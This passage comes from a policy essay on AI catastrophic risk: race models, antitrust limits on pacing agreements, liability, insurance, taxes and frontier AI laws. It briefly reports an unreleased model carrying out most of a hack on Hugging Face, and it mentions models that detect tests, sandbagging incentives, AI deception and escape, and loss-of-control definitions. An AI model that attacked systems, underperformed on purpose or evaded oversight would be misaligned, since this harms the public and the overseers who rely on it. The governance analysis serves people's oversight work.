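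In the paper's example, with a discount rate of 10% and a hazard of 1 a year, the race never ends if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. The same formula puts this threshold at five years or more for any hazard above 0.5 a year. AI companies could hardly hide a stop for that long, so delay alone seems a weak reason to expect an endless race. Shorter delays still do some harm, because each firm would rather stop second, and both go somewhat too far while they wait.

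Lack of trust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three ranges:

- If each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, both race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, they might either stop together immediately or race forever.
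- Above 17%, stopping first is often worth the risk. At even odds, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%.

These levels of trust are low only because the hazard in the example is extreme. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms race forever unless each thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to be rational. Firms need more trust to stop racing when the danger is lower, because each has less to gain from persuading its rival to stop.

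Faster news that a rival has stopped can make a race harder to end, although it helps once it is fast enough. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, with the hazard again at 1. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms may be able to stop together on an agreed date. If it arrives sooner, each firm would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Once the average delay falls below about seven months, a firm can be willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

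The results also change if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. The firms then respond to how fast the hazard is growing instead of how high it is. In the example, if the hazard grows at less than 50% a year, no level of danger will stop them, because a firm that already expects to lose everything soon has little left to protect.

### Pacing without an agreement

In a second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where a firm's maximum development speed is 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. If the technology gets ahead, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, even during a pause.

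Suppose g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5% if both move at the speed of safety research. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ whenever technology is ahead of safety, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth:

Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.10, or five percentage points, to annual growth, so pacing is worth more when the hazard λ is above 5% a year.

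That comparison alone does not guarantee pacing, because a company controls only its own speed. If its rival will race regardless, a company that slows down loses profits and gains little safety. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15% if α = 0.30 and β = 0.20. Between 5% and 15%, pacing is also an equilibrium if each company can see when the other speeds up and can respond. The companies then have to settle on the same equilibrium.

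Secrecy makes this harder. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a company could speed up without its rival noticing. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with a discount rate of 15%.

| Yearly hazard when technology is ahead of safety | Equilibrium if companies see each other at once | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
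| 6% | Racing or pacing | 1 year |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 5.8 years |
| 14% | Racing or pacing | 18 years |
| 20% | Pacing | Any length |

At a 6% hazard, a company that could hide its progress for more than a year would gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten that time by tracking internal models. But if companies can hide progress for any length of time, all of them racing can still be an equilibrium under a looser definition, however high the hazard. The calculation assumes that hidden models pose no danger before release, but an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

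Pacing also has to start early enough. At a 10% hazard, two equally advanced companies would pause if safety research could catch up within about 3.2 years. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because they would lose too much growth during the pause while existing systems remained dangerous.

### How well the models fit AI companies

A constant hazard of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years, far more than most surveyed experts expect. If the hazard were 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years, companies in the example would race. At that rate, pacing would become an equilibrium only if safety research moved at 95% or more of the companies' top speed. Profit alone is therefore unlikely to make companies slow down at the risk levels most experts consider plausible.

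In the model, a disaster harms firms only by ending their earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms care at all about the wider losses. Human extinction would also kill the founders and employees of AI companies, which gives them a reason for caution beyond profit.

Both models also assume that the firms know how large the hazard is. In reality, one company might put it at 4% and another at 10%. The first would race, and the second might then see little point in holding back. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as evidence about what rivals are doing. A serious accident might convince every company of the danger at once, but it would be dangerous to rely on that.

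In the second model, safety also improves at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. In practice, companies decide how much compute to give to safety research, and rivals can use much of what they publish, so each has a reason to let others pay for the research. A pause could also slow safety research if researchers learn most from the newest AI models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to spend on safety, but those firms cannot watch each other and adjust. None of these models lets firms do both.

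Considering only two firms makes trust seem easier than it is. The argument that rational firms will stop in time if they can observe each other perfectly extends to larger groups, but when firms are unsure about their rivals, each additional rival makes it less likely that all of them will stop. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to stop when the others do, the chance that all four will stop is only 41%, assuming their decisions are independent.

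### Why companies cannot simply agree

An enforceable contract could solve much of this problem, but US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding.

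On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

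*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The evidence in the press reports is mostly public statements, and a company can support a proposal without agreeing to carry it out. A court might therefore find no agreement. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to each other. The law allows the pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each company watches its rivals and decides for itself. To build trust, though, companies would probably need to discuss their plans and unreleased models, and those conversations could become evidence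 in a later lawsuit.

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin.

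Both positions may be reasonable, because they seem to concern different kinds of cooperation. Companies can improve their own tests and publish the results without limiting competition. Agreeing to limit how fast they improve their models would restrict competition directly, and a waiver that covered only conversations might not protect such an agreement.

A broad exemption could also be abused. Training frontier models is expensive, so companies might profit from slowing down even if it did nothing for safety. As a more limited step, regulators could issue guidance on which discussions they consider acceptable. They could revise it more easily than Congress could change a law. However, it would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits, so companies that followed it could still face claims from their own subscribers.

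## Liability, insurance and taxes

Lawsuits can also make AI developers more cautious, because developers have to pay if they are held liable for harm their AI does to other people. Under liability alone, a developer pays after the harm. With insurance, it pays a yearly premium in place of that possible bill, and with a tax, it pays the expected cost of the harm in advance.

### Negligence and strict liability

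Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

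In a hypothetical example, a new model would earn its developer $100 million, and a $10 million precaution would cut the expected harm to outsiders from $400 million to $150 million. Both negligence and strict liability give the developer a reason to take the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that has taken it doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it launches the model and keeps $90 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining $150 million of expected harm, so it expects to lose $60 million and doesn't launch. Strict liability therefore affects whether a company builds something dangerous, as well as how carefully it does so.

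Another weakness of negligence is that a victim has to show what a careful developer would have done, even though nobody knows how to reliably give a frontier model the intended goals. A company that followed common industry practice might avoid paying damages even if the practice was poor.

Strict liability can make a company too cautious if most of the benefit from its work goes to other people, as with cheap new medicines. It also gives potential victims less reason to protect themselves, for instance by securing their own servers. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a report from Oxford, recommends strict liability only for some AI harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes companies strictly liable for defective software, but it covers injuries and losses to individuals rather than damage to businesses or society as a whole.

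### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule works well if the company could never pay for the harm. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is at most $0.5 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would save the world $25 billion on average and the company $0.25 billion. A company that cared only about money would pay no more than $0.25 billion for it.

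Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company can't pay for all the damage it might cause, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Liability also gives such a company no financial reason to make a disaster less severe if it would be bankrupted either way. A company worth $50 billion, for example, loses the same amount whether the damage is $500 billion or $5 trillion.

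The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion, but even a company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a fifth of a $5 trillion loss. Its market value also overstates what a court could collect, because much of that value reflects future profits that a disaster would probably wipe out.

An article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier AI developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what the responsible company can pay. US states have a similar arrangement for insurers, which together cover claims against a competitor that fails. Joint liability would make more money available for each claim and give every company a financial interest in how carefully its rivals work. The companies would then want to inspect each other's plans, and might need protection from antitrust law to do so. Careful companies would also have to pay for the mistakes of reckless ones.

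### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to make AI developers pay for catastrophes that almost happened. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes this as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. The victims of a smaller accident would receive compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the much larger harm the developer had risked.

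Suppose an AI accident does $10 million of damage, and one $5 trillion catastrophe occurs for every 10,000 such accidents. A developer worth $50 billion would be unable to pay for $4.95 trillion of the catastrophe's damage. Punitive damages of $495 million per accident would cover that shortfall on average, and the developer would pay them while it still had money and courts still existed.

US constitutional law makes awards that large difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would be $90 million here. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when judging how bad the conduct was. Almost everyone endangered by a near miss would be outside the lawsuit.

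The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the ratio were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the award would fall to about $5 million. In 2023, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula that avoids this estimate: (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would set M and F in advance. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, theft, self-improvement and poor monitoring by the owner. If H and M are both $10 million and F is 2, an accident with three signs costs $160 million and one with all eight costs $5.12 billion. A court can decide whether an AI system deceived its owner more easily than it can decide how close the world came to disaster, but the choice of F still depends on lawmakers' view of the danger.

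Both proposals depend on accidents that happen before the catastrophe and resemble it. They would do little about a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it. Large awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide such incidents. This is a problem because outsiders learned of several of OpenAI's incidents only from the company.

The blog post *foom liability* guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. It treats developers who are too confident that their systems are safe as a bigger concern than those who knowingly run a 5% risk of killing everyone. An overconfident developer would not expect to pay damages, so liability would change its behaviour mainly if a less optimistic insurer set its premium.

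### California's lawsuit

California's case against OpenAI tests whether existing law covers a danger that has done limited harm so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*).

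OpenAI replies that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards. Bonta calls the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Public nuisance matters most for catastrophic risk because plaintiffs can ask a court to end a danger to the public, whereas a suit for compensation depends on how much damage the victim can prove. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. California's courts held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had applied public nuisance too broadly.

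Ordering OpenAI to change its practices would probably do more than making it give up profits, since an unreleased model carried out most of the attack and it is hard to say what profit came from testing it. The deception claim could backfire by encouraging companies to promise less about safety, so that they have fewer promises to break.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT, a product people already use. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Penalties of that size add up when a product harms many users, but they would hardly matter for one very large accident.

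### Liability in a race

Liability also has to compete with the fear of losing to a rival. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals, which could be companies or countries, that each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. Deployment costs I, and the AI works safely with probability π. If it does, the leader wins a prize V and the follower gets nothing. If it doesn't, each loses D. The expected payoffs are:

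Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not a rival leads, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each rival would rather lead if the prize exceeds I/π, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

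With I = $90 billion and π = 90%, the formulas give these thresholds for the prize:

| Loss to each rival in a disaster | Rivals deploy above | Leader gains on average above | Both together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 trillion | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| $1.8 trillion | $100 billion | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| $9 trillion | $100 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

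In the top row, a rival that deploys for a $150 billion prize expects to lose $45 billion. It still deploys because it would expect to lose $90 billion if the other rival deployed first.

Tan concludes that a lesser disaster, or "warning shot", would not end the race. It might convince both rivals that D is larger, but D doesn't affect when they deploy unless each thinks its own AI is safer than the other's. In that case, a larger D makes each rival hurry more, to stop the other from going first. This conclusion seems too pessimistic, even within the model. An accident could also make the rivals less confident in their own systems, and if π fell from 90% to 60%, the prize needed to trigger deployment would rise from $100 billion to $150 billion. The model also assumes that a disaster is just as likely if a rival waits, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models can respond to each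 other and sometimes slow down together.

Private liability works in Tan's model because only the leader pays it. If the leader has to pay 2D after a disaster, on top of its own loss, it deploys only when the two rivals together would gain. In the top row, 2D is $1.8 trillion. The liability is 2D because the model counts only harm to the two rivals. If the model also counted harm to the rest of the world, the liability would have to equal everyone's loss.

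Tan concedes that nobody could put up 2D if D meant global ruin, but a smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat. The leader would have to set the money aside beforehand and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The formula for 2D doesn't quite fit that rule, because under the formula the leader pays only after a disaster. If the forfeit is certain, it can be much smaller. In the top row, losing $180 billion for certain would have the same effect as a 10% chance of paying $1.8 trillion.

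Tan also proposes that the winner share the prize, as in the windfall clause. Guaranteeing the follower a third of the prize would be enough in the top row. Sharing the prize reduces the fear of losing, which liability does not do.

### Compulsory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $10 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can pay at most $1 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. If it has to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium is about $100 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk then saves it about $50 million a year, provided the insurer can see that the precaution works.

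An insurer loses money if it judges the risk badly, so it has more reason to be strict than an auditor whom the developer hires and pays. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, the US product-testing body, which began in 1894 with support from fire insurers. They needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. AI insurers could similarly require better monitoring or containment as a condition of cover. But insurance can also make developers careless, so Weil wants them to pay part of any loss themselves. Weil also wants insurers to hold enough capital to pay the claims they might face.

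A blog post from LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, describes start-ups that compete to price AI risks or sell cover for them, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. The writer, who works for the first of these, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help policyholders avoid liability. Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that they will spread good practices. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach so that its findings stay confidential, which makes it hard for insurers to learn which precautions work.

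### What insurers cover and how they set the price

Insurers already cover some AI failures. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors. Some cyber policies now cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI.

Other insurers are withdrawing. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some kinds of business cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats the withdrawal as unintentionally slowing the use of AI. The cover developers can buy is also small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged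 up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks.

The lack of past losses makes premiums hard to set. If one underwriter puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim at 0.1% and another at 5%, their fair premiums are $10 million and $500 million. Weil argues that insurers covered satellites before any record of satellite losses existed. AI insurers can start from observable evidence, such as test results and how widely a company deploys its models, and charge more where the evidence is unclear, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to inspect.

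A harder problem is that many losses could happen at once. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million, expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be within $20 million of that. If all the customers use the same AI model and it would fail for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs a hundred times that amount in reserve to cover the failure.

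Insurers also need to know who is legally responsible. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments set clear liability standards. Fathom promotes government-licensed private auditors, so it has an interest in the outcome of this debate, but the point is sound. An insurer could estimate the chance of an accident well and still misjudge the cost if courts had not decided whether the developer, the customer or nobody should pay.

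### The nuclear precedent

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with similar problems for nuclear power. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, so the government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total. Today, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do.

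Weil cites the act as proof that insurers can price a disaster they have never seen, but it is proof only for the first layer of losses, because private insurers accepted a small part of the risk and a legal cap protected the industry from the rest. The act worked for the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where insurers paid about $71 million. However, in 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $200 billion, about 12 times what the American system could pay.

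CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers. That would help victims, but if taxpayers cover those losses, developers have no financial reason to prevent them.

Catastrophe bonds could add private money to cover losses from AI. Investors hand over a sum in advance and earn interest on it, but lose the sum if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover extreme AI risks that ordinary insurers cannot, and put pressure on developers to adopt stricter standards. The payout is safe even if the developer goes bankrupt, because investors have already paid. The disaster is hard to define, though, because a fixed list of events would soon be out of date, and a developer that wrote its own list might choose unlikely events. Investors held more than $50 billion of catastrophe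 bonds in 2025, mostly for storms and earthquakes. A market of that size would cover only about 1% of a $5 trillion loss.

### Taxes and subsidies

A government could instead charge a developer for the expected harm before anything goes wrong. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing externalities in 1920. The company with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm would owe $49.5 billion, which is the expected harm minus the $0.5 billion it already bears through liability. Because the government would collect the tax in advance, collection wouldn't depend on anyone surviving a disaster. The tax would also work in Tan's model, since only the rival that deploys pays it.

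To set the tax, the government has to know the expected harm, but expert estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of 100. If the government counts only American lives, at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a tax of about $3.4 billion. A chance of one in 10,000 would justify a tax of $340 billion, which would amount to a ban for most companies.

The government also has to choose what to tax:

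- *Compute* is the easiest to measure. But a developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the chips would pay half the tax for the same danger, and safety research would pay as well unless it were exempt.
- *Capability* is closer to the danger. A tax on test scores would reward developers for making their models do badly in tests, and some models can already tell when people are testing them.
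- *Deployment* is visible in sales and usage. A tax on it would miss models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

A tax on AI development would fall equally on careful and careless developers unless the rate depended on safety. Developers might also move to countries without one. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman showed that a fixed limit can be better than a tax if harm rises steeply beyond some point. This is because a regulator that misjudges companies' costs will set the tax too low or too high and get the wrong amount of the dangerous activity. The condition of steeply rising harm fits loss of control fairly well if people could not recover once AI passed some level of capability.

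Subsidies address a different externality, the benefit of safety research to companies that did not pay for it. If a project costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to the developer and $300 million to everyone else, the developer will not pay for it alone, but a subsidy of just over $60 million makes it worthwhile. Subsidies would also give companies a reason to label ordinary product work as safety research. The two overlap, since a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell. Subsidies also do not make companies pay for the harm they cause.

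The Nobel laureate economist Roger Myerson proposes taxing AI for another reason. Myerson (2026) argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI may reduce what people can earn from education because it substitutes for human intelligence. Firms may also prefer to train machines because trained employees can demand higher wages. Myerson would use the tax to subsidise education. The rate would therefore depend on its effect on learning, and the tax would reduce catastrophic risk only by making AI more expensive.

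Myerson holds that higher safety standards "could be encouraged even without formal government regulation" and that the countries that adopt AI first have the greatest need for caution. Insurance can raise standards this way, since a bank or a large customer can require it without a new law. But Fathom warns that voluntary standards can weaken support for binding ones by making companies look accountable when they are not. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, similarly criticizes people who support liability and then use it as an argument against regulation.

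### Combining liability with tests

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles compare such policies in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assuming that nobody knows how much harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders. They find that neither requiring a regulator's approval nor requiring tests achieves the best outcome for society. If tests are cheap, requiring them and holding developers liable comes close, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm.

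A hypothetical example suggests why it helps to combine liability with testing. Suppose a new system might be harmless, might do $20 billion of damage or might do $5 trillion. A developer worth $50 billion can pay for $20 billion of damage, so liability gives it a good reason to prevent that. It could never pay for $5 trillion, but a test could catch systems that dangerous before release. A tax would have to be either the same for all three kinds of system, which would be unfair to developers of harmless ones, or based on a test as well.

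Whether liability works therefore depends on the quality of the test. A model would pass if it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, and liability would then fail for the original reason. A test before release also comes too late if the model can do damage during training or in the test itself, as happened in July.

### How far the money goes

The table adds up the money that might be available for a $5 trillion catastrophe, starting with the $50 billion developer. It assumes $10 billion of insurance, four rivals of the same size that share liability, and a federal backstop as large as the one for terrorism, which Weil says is capped at $100 billion a year.

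| Source of money | Amount | Running total as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $50 billion | 1.0% |
| Its insurer | $10 billion | 1.2% |
| Four rivals | $200 billion | 5.2% |
| Federal backstop | $100 billion | 7.2% |

Ordinary liability and insurance can deal fairly well with harms up to tens of billions of dollars, such as a serious cyberattack or the failure of a widely used product. Joint liability might extend that to hundreds of billions. Liability and insurance also provide some indirect protection against larger disasters, because precautions against ordinary break-ins, such as better containment and monitoring, make it harder for an AI system to escape.

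None of these tools puts a reliable price on the risk of extinction. After an extinction, no one would be left to sue or pay a claim, so any charge has to come beforehand, as a tax, a deposit or punitive damages for a near miss. The amount depends on an estimate of the probability of extinction. An insurer that underestimates the risk of fire loses money and raises its prices, but a government would have no such losses to show it that an extinction tax was too low.

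## What regulators require and how they look for the risk

Neither courts nor insurers can reliably price the largest AI disasters, so lawmakers have mostly told developers to look for the danger themselves and report what they find. Such rules are in force in the EU and California, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises, while the UK tests models by agreement with the companies.

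| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
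| US federal | White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None |
| UK | Testing by AISI | No frontier AI law in force | None |

The AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and any company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way.

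### Defining the risk

The Code requires providers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and AI that improves other AI without human involvement.

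This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It also doesn't require that control be hard to regain, which Stix and colleagues identify as a major difference from the International AI Safety Report. But under the AI Act, a "systemic risk" must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

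California's law, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), does have a numerical threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

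Evading control is therefore not enough, because the law also requires a foreseeable risk of mass harm. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would pass the threshold. At $10 million a life, 51 deaths would come to $510 million, about half the threshold for property damage. An earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

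The words "loss of control" appear in a separate list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. A loss of control that injures one person is enough to require a report, but the law never defines the term. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) concludes that neither California's law nor the EU Code has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight. Both also fit gradual disempowerment poorly, because California requires a single incident and the EU definition concerns control over a model. People could keep that control while losing influence over their economy and government.

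New York adopted California's definitions when it amended its law in 2026. No federal equivalent is in force. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has a much broader definition. According to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology, it includes any AI system that behaves contrary to human instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that would cover a coding agent that deletes a database by mistake.

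According to a UK House of Lords Library briefing, experts disagree about "when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk".

### Deciding which models count

Regulators first filter models by the amount of computation used in training, because companies can estimate it before training begins. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says this threshold captured every frontier model at the time. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations and include any later fine-tuning in the total. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in about 29 days and the state threshold in about 290.

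In both California and New York, the fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that trains a very powerful model before it has many customers could avoid most of these duties, although it would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

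As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to danger. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

Models that never reach the public are harder to cover. California's law applies to a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the market. The Code covers the development of those models before release, but it may not cover a research model that stays inside the company. That gap matters because such a model carried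 out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The White House accord avoids this problem of definition because it covers only six named companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### What a developer must show

A company that follows the EU Code has to work through loss of control in five steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
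3. It places the model in a risk tier. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves or the safeguards fail.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and reassesses the model before going ahead. It may have to delay, restrict or withdraw the model.

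The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can form their own view. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

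This is the most demanding process of the five jurisdictions, but the company chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. Its estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and both might be following the Code.

California requires less. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and handles the danger that a model might get round oversight inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments.

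Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. That is slightly too strong, because a company must provide any safeguards it promises in its framework. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a company can comply with a framework that commits it to very little.

New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is nearly identical to California's on this point, except that it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. The two states may differ more later, because New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency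 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will also pay for the oversight through assessments, according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50.

The laws differ far more in their penalties than in their text. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

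### What assessors measure

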